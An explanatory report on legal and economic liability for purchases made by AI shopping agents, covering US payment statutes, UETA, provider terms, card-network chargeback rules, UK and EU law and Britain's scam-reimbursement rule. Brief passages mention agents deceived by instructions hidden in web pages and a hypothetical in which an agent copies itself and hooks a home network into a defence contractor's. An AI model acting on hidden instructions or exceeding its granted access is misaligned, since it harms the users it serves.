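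When a dispute succeeds, the issuer credits the cardholder, but Goodwin points out that the merchant bears the loss in practice. The merchant's payment processor can also penalize it for too many disputes. Large merchants can use contracts to shift the risk to the company behind the agent, but small ones rarely have the bargaining power. Goodwin also expects some customers who simply dislike the agent's choice to describe this as a failure of acceptance or delivery. These rights cover only credit cards, although the card networks' own chargeback rules can give debit card users some of the same remedies.

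### Undoing the contract

A user might also challenge the purchase itself. Every state except New York has enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law on electronic contracts. Under UETA, software can make a binding contract even if no person reviewed its actions. Section 10 sets out three steps for dealing with errors.

1. The parties may have agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors. If one party followed it and the other did not, and following it would have caught the error, the party that followed it can escape the effect of the error.
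2. An individual can escape an "error made by the individual in dealing with the electronic agent of another person", if that electronic agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The individual must give prompt notice on learning of the error, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have benefited from them.
3. In all other cases, the ordinary law of mistake and the parties' contract apply.

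The parties can't contract out of the second or third step. Building on this, Stern and Greenwood argue that customers can reverse a purchase if a shopping assistant offers no way to prevent or correct errors, regardless of the provider's disclaimers. They advise providers to let customers review purchases before they become final. This would help the provider too, because a customer who could have corrected an order but didn't has arguably adopted it.

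It is doubtful whether section 10 goes that far. The second step fits a shopper who mistakenly types 100 instead of 10 on a website run by the seller's software. In the mug example, the user asked for one mug and the user's own agent made the error. The seller's website probably also showed the quantity and let the buyer change it.

Stern and Greenwood's reading works better if the user mistypes an instruction to the agent, because the user then makes an error while dealing with software that belongs to another company, the provider. But the seller who shipped the mugs is a separate company, and it isn't clear that the user could escape the contract with the seller because of a badly designed form in the provider's app. Section 10 also only undoes the effect of a mistaken record and doesn't require the provider to pay for the mugs.

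The first step may be more useful. A merchant that joins AP2 commits to checking the cart against the user's signed limits. If a court treated that check as an agreed security procedure, and the merchant skipped it and shipped 100 mugs against a signed limit of one, the user might be able to avoid the purchase. But the user and merchant would need to have agreed to use the procedure, and they may never have dealt with each other directly.

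The third step leads to the law of mistake, which helps the buyer only if the facts are favorable. One party's mistake can undo a contract if it concerned a basic assumption and had a material effect, and if that party did not bear the risk of the mistake. The other party must also have known or had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable. In Stern and Greenwood's example, the hotel in Paris, France, might have had reason to know because the agent left a note about a conference in Texas, but most merchants see an ordinary order. A merchant could also argue that people who use agents, knowing that agents make mistakes, have accepted the risk.

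### Claims against the provider

If the bank, the issuer and the merchant all have valid defenses, the user's only remaining claim is against the provider. No US payment statute settles that dispute. Goodwin considers it "where the real risk lives" and expects courts to decide case by case under the common law, looking at what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. The user could claim that the provider broke its contract, or that the provider acted as the user's legal agent and exceeded its authority.

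Such a claim is easiest to make when the agent broke a setting that the provider's app offered. It is harder when the agent broke a condition the user never stated. Goodwin imagines an agent that books a connecting flight matching all the user's specifications but leaving only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user can argue that a usable ticket was an obvious condition, while the provider can answer that nobody mentioned it. *AI agents are going to test the limits of bank compliance*, an opinion article in the trade publication American Banker, suggests that liability could shift to the AI platform if an agent acts improperly, but someone would still have to show that booking this flight was improper.

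Even when a user has a good claim, the provider's terms can limit what they recover. OpenAI's US consumer terms and Anthropic's consumer terms, in the versions in force in 2025, both supplied the service "as is", meaning without a promise that it would work correctly. OpenAI limited its total liability to the greater of $100 and what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Anthropic's limit was the greater of $100 and the previous six months' payments. A subscriber paying $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic. Either amount would have covered Fowler's eggs, but not a $400 plane ticket or Wagman's $5,000 holiday. Companies revise these terms often, and consumer law in some places overrides such limits, but a cap based on subscription fees does not reflect how much an agent can spend.

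A provider that uses another company's model may also have trouble recovering its losses from the developer. Stern and Greenwood found that many model developers' contracts place much of the liability on the provider. Some require the provider to indemnify the developer with no promise in return, and leave the provider's liability for certain claims uncapped. Others are more even-handed. Under one of the harsher contracts, a small provider could have to compensate its users for a model's error and also indemnify the developer if someone sued the developer.

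A provider could come under Regulation E by holding consumers' accounts, or by issuing an access device and agreeing to provide electronic transfers, because the regulation defines a company that does either as a financial institution. A wallet that only stores the details of other companies' cards doesn't count as a prepaid account, but one that can hold money may. Providers therefore have a legal as well as a practical reason to let another company hold the money.

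### The UK and the EU

Under British and European law too, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. Otherwise the bank must refund it by the end of the next business day, and a record that somebody used the card isn't necessarily enough to prove consent. If a card is lost or stolen, the customer bears at most €50 of the loss in the EU and £35 in the UK. Customers lose that protection if they were grossly negligent, whereas American debit card users keep their liability limits even if they were careless. A European bank might argue that giving a password to an agent was grossly negligent.

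European law protects payers more on price. Under a rule that UK law shares, a payer who authorised a card payment without fixing the exact amount can ask within eight weeks for a refund if the amount was more than they could reasonably have expected. This might help a user whose agent bought 100 mugs, unless the bank could show that the agent had confirmed the total on the user's behalf. It wouldn't help a user whose agent bought a coat in the wrong size.

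Consumers in the EU and the UK can also cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, although they may have to pay to send the goods back. This right would cover the unwanted coat, but it doesn't extend to plane tickets or to hotel rooms booked for particular dates, so it wouldn't help the family on the wrong holiday. In the UK, section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act makes a credit card issuer jointly liable with the seller for items costing more than £100 and up to £30,000, but only if the seller has breached the contract or misrepresented what it sold.

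The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects without proof of negligence. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and compensates only for death and injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Its recitals exclude pure economic loss, which is money lost without any such harm, like the price of an unwanted plane ticket. To recover that money, a user would have to rely on contract law or on national rules.

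### What regulators are doing

Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that US federal banking agencies spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, while state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction. The attorneys general may not need to wait for Congress. Stern and Greenwood expect that state authorities could investigate agents' mistakes as unfair or deceptive practices under existing consumer law if the mistakes hurt enough customers.

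New York's Department of Financial Services opened an inquiry around the start of December 2026 into AI agents that deal with consumers, including agents that make purchases. Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Wants to Know How AI Is Being Used* (2026) reports that the department wants information from financial firms, AI developers and others on four topics: uses, benefits and risks; data and training; the actions agents take and the controls on them; and cybersecurity. Acting Superintendent Kaitlin Asrow said the responses would inform future policy. Compensation for users isn't one of the four topics, but the answers on controls should show which companies could have stopped a bad purchase.

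PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reports that regulators are considering whether banks are unfairly trying to use their new terms to hold customers liable for what agents do. If regulators find the terms unfair, banks could have to stop using the broadest clauses, such as Citi's on hacked tools. That finding wouldn't by itself change the rule on exceeded authority, which comes from the regulations and their official comments.

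The table shows how the US rules apply to a consumer's purchase. It leaves out card network rules, goodwill refunds and any successful claim against the provider. Where no court has ruled, it gives the more likely outcome.

| Case | Who bears the loss: debit card or bank transfer | Who bears the loss: credit card |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger uses the agent or its credentials | The bank, apart from the user's $50, or more if the user reports late | The issuer or merchant; the user owes $50 at most, and often nothing for an online theft |
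| The agent breaks an explicit instruction | The user | The user, or the merchant if the user refuses the goods and wins the dispute |
| The agent misreads an ambiguous instruction | The user | Usually the user; the merchant if the goods did not arrive as agreed |
| A third party deceives the agent | The user if the agent made the payment; mostly the bank if a thief took the credentials and paid | Unsettled: the issuer or merchant if the payment counts as initiated through fraud, otherwise the user |
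| The agent does as told and the user regrets it | The user, unless the shop accepts returns | The user, unless the shop accepts returns |

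## How card networks allocate fraud losses and charge for them

Banks settle almost all card disputes out of court, under rules that Visa, Mastercard and the other networks write. These rules often treat cardholders better than the statutes require, and they are the obvious model for making an AI provider compensate its users. When a thief uses a card, the cardholder usually gets the money back, and the industry recovers the cost through small charges on billions of ordinary purchases. The shop often ends up paying for the fraud, and whether the model would work for agents depends partly on who pays.

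### A disputed payment, step by step

Suppose a thief enters a stolen card number on a clothing shop's website and orders a $74 coat.

1. The cardholder notices the charge and tells the issuer, which usually credits the $74 while it investigates.
2. The issuer chooses a reason code, the network's label for a type of complaint. Visa's code for an online or telephone purchase that the cardholder denies making is 10.4.
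3. The issuer sends the dispute through the network and takes the $74 back from the acquirer. The acquirer takes it from the merchant, usually with a fee on top.
4. The merchant accepts the loss or contests it with evidence.
5. The issuer reviews the evidence. If the two banks still disagree, they can ask the network to arbitrate, although the fees make that pointless for a coat.

The reason code chosen for a dispute determines what the merchant has to prove. *Dispute reason codes*, a guide from the payment processor Adyen, groups the codes under headings such as fraud, processing errors and consumer disputes, and shows which ones a merchant can contest and by when. According to *The dispute file is the spec*, a newsletter from TinyFish, a company that sells web agents, when a cardholder denies making an online purchase, Visa looks for proof that someone verified the cardholder's identity,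 that the goods went to a verified address, and that the device and card match an earlier undisputed purchase.

The clothing shop can't prove any of this, since it sent the coat to an address the thief chose. It loses the coat and the $74. If the shop has gone out of business by then, the acquirer bears the loss, so acquirers have a reason to be careful about which merchants they accept.

Apgar's Mastercard-sponsored report, *Chargebacks*, puts the value of card payments charged back to merchants in 2025 at $34 billion. The total includes chargebacks over complaints about goods as well as fraud.

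### What "zero liability" covers

The statutes let a bank charge a fraud victim up to $50, or more on a debit card if the victim reports late. But under the networks' "zero liability" policies, cardholders owe nothing for unauthorised payments if they meet certain conditions, according to *The Next AI Frontier*, a guide by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. For example, the networks expect cardholders to look after their cards and report problems promptly, and they exclude some prepaid and business cards. No statute requires these policies. The networks impose them on issuers by contract and can change the conditions.

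A zero-liability policy removes the cardholder's share of an unauthorised loss, but it doesn't make more payments count as unauthorised. A user whose agent pays $95 for a coat despite an $80 limit still has to argue that the agent lacked authority.

Cardholders also bear more of the losses from fraud than the name of the policy suggests. The Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs* (2025) has the latest official figures for debit cards. It covers banks with at least $10 billion in assets and leaves out cash withdrawals. Fraud cost $17.63 for every $10,000 spent in 2023, and cardholders bore 21.8% of that, up from less than 1.8% in 2011. Prepaid cards account for part of the rise, because their holders bore more than half of the fraud losses on those cards. Some other cardholders presumably bore losses because they reported the fraud too late or never noticed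 it.

Multiplying the total loss rate by each group's share gives the amounts in this table.

| Who bore the debit card fraud | 2011, per $10,000 spent | 2023, per $10,000 spent |
|---|---|---|
| Merchants | $3.00 | $8.80 |
| Issuers | $4.70 | $5.00 |
| Cardholders | $0.10 | $3.80 |
| Total | $7.80 | $17.60 |

Fraud more than doubled as a share of spending, and merchants and cardholders, rather than banks, absorbed nearly all of the increase. This weakens the case for citing cards as proof that a company can promise refunds and pay for them out of its fees, because the issuer makes the promise and merchants cover the largest share of the cost.

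### Two liability shifts

Merchants' losses grew partly because more shopping moved online, where merchants bear most of the cost of fraud. The networks also changed the rules for in-person payments in October 2015.

Until then, the issuer usually bore the loss when a thief used a counterfeit card in an American shop. A magnetic stripe holds the same data for every purchase, so a thief who copied the stripe could make a working card. A chip generates a new code for each payment, so a thief can't reuse an old one. But the chip helps only if the bank has put one on the card and the shop has a machine to read it, so neither had much reason to spend money before the other did.

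The networks solved this by moving counterfeit losses to whichever side had failed to adopt chips. If the bank had issued a chip card and the shop still swiped the stripe, the shop's side paid. If the shop had a chip reader, or the card had no chip, the issuer kept paying. The networks didn't force shops to replace their machines, so a shop that rarely saw fraud could keep its old one and take the risk. Fuel stations had until 2021 to upgrade their pumps. Wagman cites this shift as a model for agents because it gave companies a strong incentive to install a safeguard.

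A chip can't protect a purchase when the buyer only types in the card number. For online payments, the networks offer 3-D Secure, which lets the merchant ask the issuer to confirm the buyer's identity during checkout. The issuer receives details of the purchase and the device. It may approve the buyer without asking them to do anything, or it may request a one-time code or approval in the banking app. If the issuer confirms the buyer and the payment still turns out to be fraudulent, the issuer normally bears the loss instead of the merchant.

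3-D Secure therefore rewards merchants for using a safeguard, whereas the chip rule penalised them for lacking one. The two also differ in how widely merchants use them. European law requires strong authentication for most online payments, but American merchants can choose, and many avoid 3-D Secure because an extra step at checkout loses sales. Neither liability shift covers complaints about the goods, so the merchant still pays for a torn coat even if the issuer confirmed the buyer's identity.

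### What happened to fraud after the chip

Visa reported that by March 2019 counterfeit fraud had fallen 87% since September 2015 at American shops that had installed chip readers. That figure slightly overstates the chip's effect, because thieves with counterfeit cards could go to shops that hadn't upgraded.

They could also go online. Another Federal Reserve survey found that fraud on in-person card payments fell by about a fifth between 2015 and 2016, while fraud on remote payments, which are mostly online, rose by about a third. The Federal Reserve describes this as card fraud shifting from shops to remote purchases in response to the chip.

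By 2023, remote purchases accounted for 54.3% of debit card fraud losses and counterfeit cards for 17.5%. Remote fraud alone cost about $9.60 for every $10,000 spent on debit cards, a higher rate than for all debit card fraud in 2011. The number of remote debit purchases grew by nearly 18% a year between 2009 and 2019 and even faster during the pandemic, so some of that fraud would have happened without the chip, though the figures don't show how much.

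They do show that a safeguard can work very well on the fraud it was designed for while total losses keep rising. For example, if merchants and providers make agents hard to impersonate, thieves may put more effort into deceiving genuine agents with hidden text on web pages.

### How the charge for fraud is built in

Issuers recover their share of the losses mainly from interchange, a fee that the merchant's bank pays the issuer on each purchase and passes on to the merchant. The United States has no federal cap on credit card interchange. For debit cards from larger banks, the Federal Reserve's Regulation II caps interchange at 21 cents plus 0.05% of the purchase, with another cent allowed for banks that meet fraud-prevention standards (Federal Reserve, *Average Debit Card Interchange Fee by Payment Card Network*).

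The 0.05% is the part meant for fraud losses. On the $74 coat, it comes to 3.7 cents out of a maximum fee of about 26 cents. If the family paid for Wagman's $5,000 holiday in one debit card transaction, it would be $2.50.

That percentage is close to issuers' average loss in 2023, when they bore 28.3% of debit card fraud, or almost exactly 0.05% of spending. The Federal Reserve (2023) nevertheless proposed a lower cap, noting that the issuer losses behind the percentage had fallen since it wrote the rule. It bases the percentage on the median bank's losses, which can fall while the average for all spending stays level. The proposal would cut the percentage to 0.04% and the fixed part to 14.4 cents, according to *Merchants Welcome Court Ruling on Debit Card Swipe Fees* by the Merchants Payments Coalition, a lobby group.

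Interchange is a poor example of an insurance premium, however, because most of it has nothing to do with fraud. On the networks that handle most debit purchases, the average fee under the cap was 22 cents in 2023, on an average purchase of about $49. At 0.05% of the purchase, the issuer's fraud losses would account for about 2.5 cents of the fee. Processing a payment cost issuers another 4 cents on average. The rest can go towards running accounts, staffing call centres and profit. The American Bankers Association, a trade group, argues that many issuers can't recover even the costs that the rule recognises. About a fifth of the banks under the cap can't, but they handle less than 1% of the payments.

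An AI provider that copied this system would also need to know how much risks vary around the average. In 2023, fraud losses per $10,000 were $6.70 for debit payments on the networks that traditionally used PINs and more than $312 for prepaid cards. The risks could easily differ as much between an agent that reorders groceries and one that books holidays.

Merchants fund issuers' fraud losses through interchange and bear their own through chargebacks. Remote purchases made up a little under half of debit card spending in 2023, so by a rough calculation, the fraud on them came to about 20 cents per $100, or 15 cents on a $74 coat. Merchants bore 65.1% of remote fraud losses, or about 10 of those 15 cents.

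### The court ruling on the debit cap

Regulation II may change. On 26 October 2026 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the Federal Reserve must rewrite it. Two North Dakota trade associations, one for retailers and one for fuel sellers, sued in 2021, and Corner Post, a truck stop that belongs to both, joined later. They argued that the rule let banks charge too much. KFGO's *Appeals court upholds ruling in favor of North Dakota truck stop* (2026) reports that the three judges were unanimous, but that the ruling won't take effect until the Federal Reserve has had a chance to appeal. The existing cap therefore still applied in early December.

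Fraud losses are among the costs in dispute. The Durbin Amendment, the 2010 law behind the cap, requires the Federal Reserve to consider an issuer's incremental cost of authorising, clearing and settling a particular payment, and to disregard costs that aren't specific to a payment. Merchants say that fraud losses don't belong in the first group. The Federal Reserve's *Linneys Pizza v Fed Appellee Brief* (2026), filed in a similar case, argues that they do, because each loss comes from processing a specific payment that looked valid and later proved fraudulent.

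Other courts have sided with the Federal Reserve. According to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA files amicus brief urging Eighth Circuit to reverse vacatur* (2026), a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the rule in 2014, and a court in Kentucky rejected the challenge in the Linney's Pizza case. An appeal was still pending before the Sixth Circuit in early November, so the two appeals courts could disagree.

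Regulation II wouldn't limit what an AI provider could charge for covering its users' losses, because it governs only the fees that debit card issuers receive. But the litigation shows that when a company bundles the cost of expected losses into a larger fee, outsiders can't easily tell how much of the fee pays for the protection.

### What the networks have decided about agents

*Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) reports that Visa released a framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026. TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed* lists four requirements: defined payment instructions, a check of the user's identity, the cardholder's acknowledgement of their responsibility, and retention of order confirmations for 120 days. Visa generally allows cardholders 120 days to dispute a purchase, so the confirmation should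 still be available for most disputes.

The third requirement could matter most to users. TinyFish's *Market Pulse* summarizes the rules as making cardholders responsible for what their agents do. An acknowledgement can't take away a consumer's rights under the payment statutes. But zero liability is the networks' own promise, and Visa can decide that it doesn't cover an agent the cardholder chose to use.

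Visa revised its rules again on 24 October. Chargeflow, a company that handles chargebacks for merchants, reports that the new edition adds duties for the platforms that run agents but no separate rules for disputes about agent purchases. Those disputes will count towards the existing limits above which Visa's monitoring programme flags a merchant. Mastercard has introduced registered identities for agents and controls for consumers but, like Visa, has no reason code for an agent's mistake.

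American Express has gone further by committing to cover erroneous purchases made by registered agents on its network, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*. It can do this without persuading thousands of other banks to accept the cost, because it often acts as issuer, network and acquirer in the same payment. The commitment's value will depend on which agents register and what American Express accepts as an error.

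A Visa or Mastercard user with a more ordinary complaint has to file it under an existing code. Suppose the agent orders the $74 coat in the wrong size. The user can't honestly say that the coat didn't match the shop's description or that it never arrived. The remaining option is to claim that the purchase was unauthorised, under code 10.4, the same code used for the thief.

Evidora's *Agentic Commerce, June 2026* (2026), a vendor's blog post, imagines a disputed agent purchase. An agent buys running shoes, the shop delivers them on time, and 42 days later the cardholder denies having authorised the purchase. The issuer sides with the cardholder, even though the shop's fraud checks found nothing wrong. A real merchant might do better if it could produce a signed mandate. Without one, it would struggle to supply the evidence that Visa normally wants. The order may have come from the provider's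 servers and used a new payment token, neither of which would match the customer's earlier purchases. The merchant could then bear the loss for a mistake it had no way to detect.

### Where the comparison with cards works

Card fraud is manageable because card payments are small and numerous, as many agent purchases will be. On the networks that handle most debit payments, about one payment in 830 was fraudulent in 2023, and the average loss was about $70. With so many payments, a bank can predict its yearly fraud losses well enough to budget for them, even though it cannot predict which payments will be fraudulent.

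A provider could do the same once it had a record of its agents' mistakes. But it couldn't simply use the card industry's rate, because agents might lose more. An agent that wasted one purchase in a hundred would lose about 1% of what it spent, nearly six times the debit card fraud rate.

Another strength of the card system is its common rules. The cardholder's and merchant's banks have already agreed to use the same codes and deadlines and to accept the same final decision, so the cardholder and merchant don't have to deal with each other's banks. Without similar rules for agents, a user with a complaint might have to argue separately with the provider, the wallet company and the shop.

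Evidence in disputes over agent transactions could be better than it is for cards. Eaton (2026), in *Agentic Commerce*, points out that a disputed card payment typically shows little more than the merchant's name, the time and the amount. An agent can record the instruction, the limits, the options it considered and the approval. Eaton works for Chargebacks911, which sells dispute services to merchants, and she expects these records to help merchants defeat invalid claims. The records could help users just as much if the company holding them has to hand them over. But card disputes have no standard place for them yet. The public guides that TinyFish examined have no field for a mandate and no category of evidence for how an agent interpreted a limit.

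### Where it breaks down

The card system mostly decides questions of fact, such as whether the cardholder made the payment or whether the goods arrived. Whether an agent chose well is a matter of judgement. Eaton gives the example of a television that meets the customer's size and budget requirements and arrives on time, but that the customer decides a week later was a bad choice. A new reason code for "agent error" would give the customer a category to file the dispute under, but somebody would still have to decide what a competent agent would have bought, and a bank's dispute department has no particular skill at that.

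A second difficulty is that the provider is outside the chain that returns the money. The network can take $74 from the acquirer because the acquirer is a member, and the acquirer can take it from the merchant because the merchant signed a contract. Neither has a similar claim on the provider whose agent picked the wrong size. This is probably the easiest difficulty to fix. Networks already reach many non-members by making a member bank responsible for them, and Visa showed in its October rules that it is willing to impose duties on agent platforms. Visa could add a duty to reimburse, backed by a deposit or by a bank that agreed to pay if the platform didn't.

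It is less certain that the networks would want to. Wagman argues that private standards are weak on liability because every company involved in setting them would prefer someone else to bear the loss. Her own example of the chip shift is evidence against this, since private networks designed it and imposed it on banks and shops that had good reason to object. But few banks or large shops could do without Visa and Mastercard, whereas an AI company with a billion weekly users has more bargaining power, and the networks are competing for its business.

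The chip is the hardest part of the card system to copy for AI agents. It worked as the basis for a liability rule because the payment record showed whether the shop had used it, and using it reliably stopped counterfeiting. Several of the new tools for agents meet the first condition, since a record can show whether the merchant used them. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes a cryptographic way for merchants to tell approved agents from other bots, and a signed mandate lets a merchant compare a cart with the user's limits. A network could already make merchants who skip either check pay for the resulting loss.

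That rule would deal with impostors and with the order for 100 self-heating mugs. It would do little about bad choices, because an approved agent can make one while staying within every signed limit. To address bad choices, a network would need a test that a provider could run before a purchase and that reliably caught poor judgement. Without one, the network could still make the provider pay for the mistakes, but the provider could not escape liability by adopting a standard safeguard, as a shop could by installing a chip reader.

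## Whether the agent's provider should bear the loss

No standard safeguard prevents bad choices, so a provider that had to compensate users would pay for some mistakes it couldn't have prevented. The usual argument for making it pay anyway comes from the economics of accidents.

### The economic argument

Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally put the cost of an accident on the "least-cost avoider", the party that could have avoided it most cheaply. A company that has to pay for accidents will prevent those that cost less to prevent than to pay for.

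Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider's agents buy 10,000 coats a year and 200 arrive in the wrong size. Each error costs the user $20 in postage and trouble, for a total of $4,000. The provider could halve these errors by having the agent check each size against past orders, at a cost of $500 a year. Users could also halve them by spending an extra half minute reading each order, which would cost $1,500 in total if they value their time at $18 an hour.

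The provider's check is the better value, since it costs $500 and saves $2,000. But if users bear the loss, the provider saves $500 by not adding the check. In theory, users could pay the provider to add it, but they would first need to know how often its agents get sizes wrong, and only the provider is likely to know that.

Robert Cooter and Edward Rubin applied this kind of reasoning to payments in *A Theory of Loss Allocation for Consumer Payments* (1987). Facciolo's *Unauthorized Payment Transactions and Who Should Bear the Losses* lists their three principles as loss spreading (losses should go to a party that can spread them over many people), loss reduction (those who can prevent losses should have a reason to be careful) and loss imposition (making the right party pay should cost little). If only the bank can reduce a loss, Cooter and Rubin would hold it strictly liable, so it would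 pay whether or not it was careless. If the customer can also reduce the loss, they would still ignore carelessness but divide the loss, with a low limit on the customer's share.

Applied to AI agents, the case for provider liability has four premises:

1. The provider can prevent most agent errors more cheaply than the user can.
2. It can spread the remaining losses over many users.
3. Bearing the losses will make it invest in prevention.
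4. Deciding who should pay won't cost much.

### Who can prevent a mistake most cheaply

A provider sees all its agents' mistakes, can test a fix before releasing it, and can protect every user with one change. Facciolo quotes the legal scholar Ronald Mann, who explains the card rules by arguing that in systems that depend on technology, the best way to reduce losses is usually to change the design, which only the operator can do.

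Users are also bad at checking their transactions. Facciolo retells a security blog's story about someone who went through their late mother's bank account and found that a pornography website had been taking $75 a month. Neither parent had noticed in five years, and the site had taken about $4,500. People who use an agent to avoid thinking about shopping are unlikely to be more attentive.

But users know things that the provider doesn't. A parent who wants a waterproof school coat can say so in one word, which is easier than teaching an agent to guess it. Users also decide how much access to give. Someone who lets an agent spend up to $5,000 a week on groceries, because that was quicker than choosing a sensible limit, has created a risk they could easily have avoided.

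The provider still has a lot of influence over both problems because it designs the conversation and the settings. It can have the agent ask whether the coat needs to keep out rain, set a low default limit and make permissions expire. It can also learn from thousands of orders which questions are worth asking. But if the user answers a clear question wrongly or overrides a sensible limit, the user could have prevented the mistake more easily than the provider. Some mistakes also aren't worth the effort of preventing. If the agent has to ask about every detail of an $8 pair of gloves, it saves the user little effort over buying them in person.

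*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models how users, providers and the platforms where agents operate each invest in making delegation work. Users specify preferences and monitor the agent, providers make it reliable, and platforms work on authentication and fraud prevention. The paper is about who should control an agent's access to an account, but one result also applies to liability. The provider invests too little in safety when other people bear some of the harm, because it gains only part of the benefit. Liability would correct that, but by the same logic, making the provider pay for every loss would give users and platforms less reason to take care.

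Charging the provider for a merchant's deception seems unfair, because the merchant could stop misleading agents and keeps the profit. Wagman's list of those who might bear a loss includes the merchant whose agent "extracted worse terms" and the platform that ranked the options. But charging the provider is practical because a user sees only one bad purchase, while the provider can see that 300 of its agents lost money at the same shop. The provider can then block the shop, and it has enough at stake to pursue the merchant.

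### The provider and the model developer

When an assistant runs on another firm's model, either the assistant's provider or the model's developer can be responsible for a mistake. If the assistant buys the wrong size because it can't look up past orders, only the provider can fix that. If the model tends to follow instructions hidden in web pages, the developer can reduce that tendency for every assistant that uses the model, while each provider can only work around it.

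A common answer is that competition will pass the cost back to the developer. Providers that pay for errors will prefer models that make fewer of them, and will ask developers to cover some of the claims. This only works if providers have a real choice of model and enough bargaining power. Stern and Greenwood found that many developers' contracts currently shift liability away from the developer.

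It can also be hard to establish whose software failed. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household that lets Claude speed up its internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, and some of them consult a service based on a GPT model. A group of smaller agents running on Qwen, a Chinese model, examines the router. Three months later, the FBI calls because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody can identify the agent that approved the connection. A holiday booking could easily involve a similar mix of agents running on different companies' models.

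The user doesn't need to work this out to make a claim, because they know which company supplied the agent. That is a good reason for the provider to pay first. The provider can then try to recover the loss from the developer, and it is better placed than the user to do so because it has the logs and can tell a recurring fault from a single odd purchase.

### When the provider can't pay

Spreading losses is attractive because losing $400 on a plane ticket could strain a family's budget for a month, but the same loss is small when divided among all of a provider's users. If 1,000 of a provider's million users lose that much in a year, the total is $400,000, or 40 cents per user.

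This calculation holds only if the agents' mistakes are mostly unrelated. A faulty update could make every agent misread dates on the same weekend. If 100,000 agents then each bought a wrong $400 ticket, the provider would owe $40 million at once, and a start-up with $2 million in the bank couldn't pay. The start-up might also have taken too little care beforehand, because any loss above $2 million would fall on its users and other creditors. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when it doesn't have the money to pay what a court orders.

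Liability could give poorly funded providers an advantage. A well-funded provider has to charge enough to cover its expected claims, while a rival that would go bankrupt in a bad year can charge less. The remedy is to require each provider to set money aside in advance or have a solvent company agree to pay in its place, although either requirement would make it harder for honest small firms to compete.

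### Cash machines in Britain and America

Early cash machines are an example of how liability affects security. When a customer denied making a withdrawal, American law required the bank to show that the customer had authorised it. When Dorothy Judd sued Citibank over a withdrawal she disputed, the judge rejected the bank's claim that its systems were infallible, because no customer could have disproved it. British banks could much more easily tell customers that the machine was right.

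Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, surveyed how these systems failed in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993). He found that most frauds came from implementation errors and management failures, and fewer from technical attacks such as code-breaking. His *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail* (2015) describes a case in which 2,000 people sued 13 banks for £2 million in refunds, with Anderson as an expert witness. The banks had made poor design choices. One was to store an encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic stripe without tying it to the account number, so a thief could use a PIN he knew with somebody else's account. Another was to print the full account number on receipts, where a thief who had watched a customer type the PIN could find it.

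Customers could cover the keypad with a hand, but only the banks could redesign the stripe or the receipt. Anderson thought American banks had better security partly because they were generally liable for disputed withdrawals. A contributor to *Re: Most People don't Think about Security* (1994), a cryptography mailing list exchange, summed up Anderson's point as "if you pay for failures, you worry about the security". Someone replied that banks had just become better at covering up the abuse, and had never admitted it could happen unless the customer disclosed the PIN.

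Such cover-ups weaken the comparison, because a bank that blames its customers for disputed withdrawals doesn't count those withdrawals as fraud. The two countries also differed in many ways besides this law, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference in security came from liability.

The British banks' experience supports a narrower lesson for AI agents, which is that a company has little reason to look for its own faults if it can reject complaints without investigating them. A provider that holds the only full copy of the user's conversation with the agent could be in the same position. The comparison is less useful for errors of judgement, because who made a withdrawal is a matter of fact, and the banks knew how to fix a badly designed magnetic stripe once they had found the problem.

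### Britain's rule on bank-transfer scams

Britain has since tried making payment firms liable for a different kind of fraud. In an authorised push payment scam, a fraudster tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. The victim made the payment themselves, so the rules on unauthorised payments don't apply. These scams are therefore the closest large-scale parallel to an agent being tricked by hidden text into paying a fake shop.

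Since 7 October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most of these victims. The victim's bank normally pays within five business days and splits the cost equally with the firm that received the money. The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and charities, up to £85,000 per claim. The bank can deduct an excess of up to £100, and it can refuse to pay a customer who wasn't careful enough. It can do neither if the customer's vulnerability made the scam hard to resist.

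By the end of March 2026, firms had repaid £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in eligible claims, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026). That percentage excludes scams the rule doesn't cover. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, counts nearly all confirmed scams and finds that firms' repayments rose from 54% to 65% of losses.

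Whether the firms prevented more scams matters more for the argument about AI providers. In the rule's first year, the value of scams was about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The firms with the most to lose improved the most. The five that had received the most scam money, relative to all the payments they received, cut that rate by 52% to 94%. The largest cut among the five with the lowest rates was 23%. Receiving firms had generally paid nothing before the rule, so their incentive changed the most. One firm told Frontier Economics that the new liability led to a review by its chief executive, new fraud-detection models and holds on risky payments. Its losses were about 50% below its forecast.

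Some of this improvement might have happened without the rule. Firms with an unusually bad 2023 would tend to do better afterwards, and those with weak controls had the easiest improvements to make. The rule also applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group.

Figures from UK Finance, the banks' trade body, look much worse. It recorded a 19% rise in scam losses in 2025, to £576.4 million, according to Payment Expert (2026). Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports a further 22% rise in the first half of 2026. UK Finance includes international payments and counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, whereas Frontier Economics counts it when the victim pays. Victims of investment scams can take 18 months to report them, so part of the 2025 rise probably came from scams that began before the rule.

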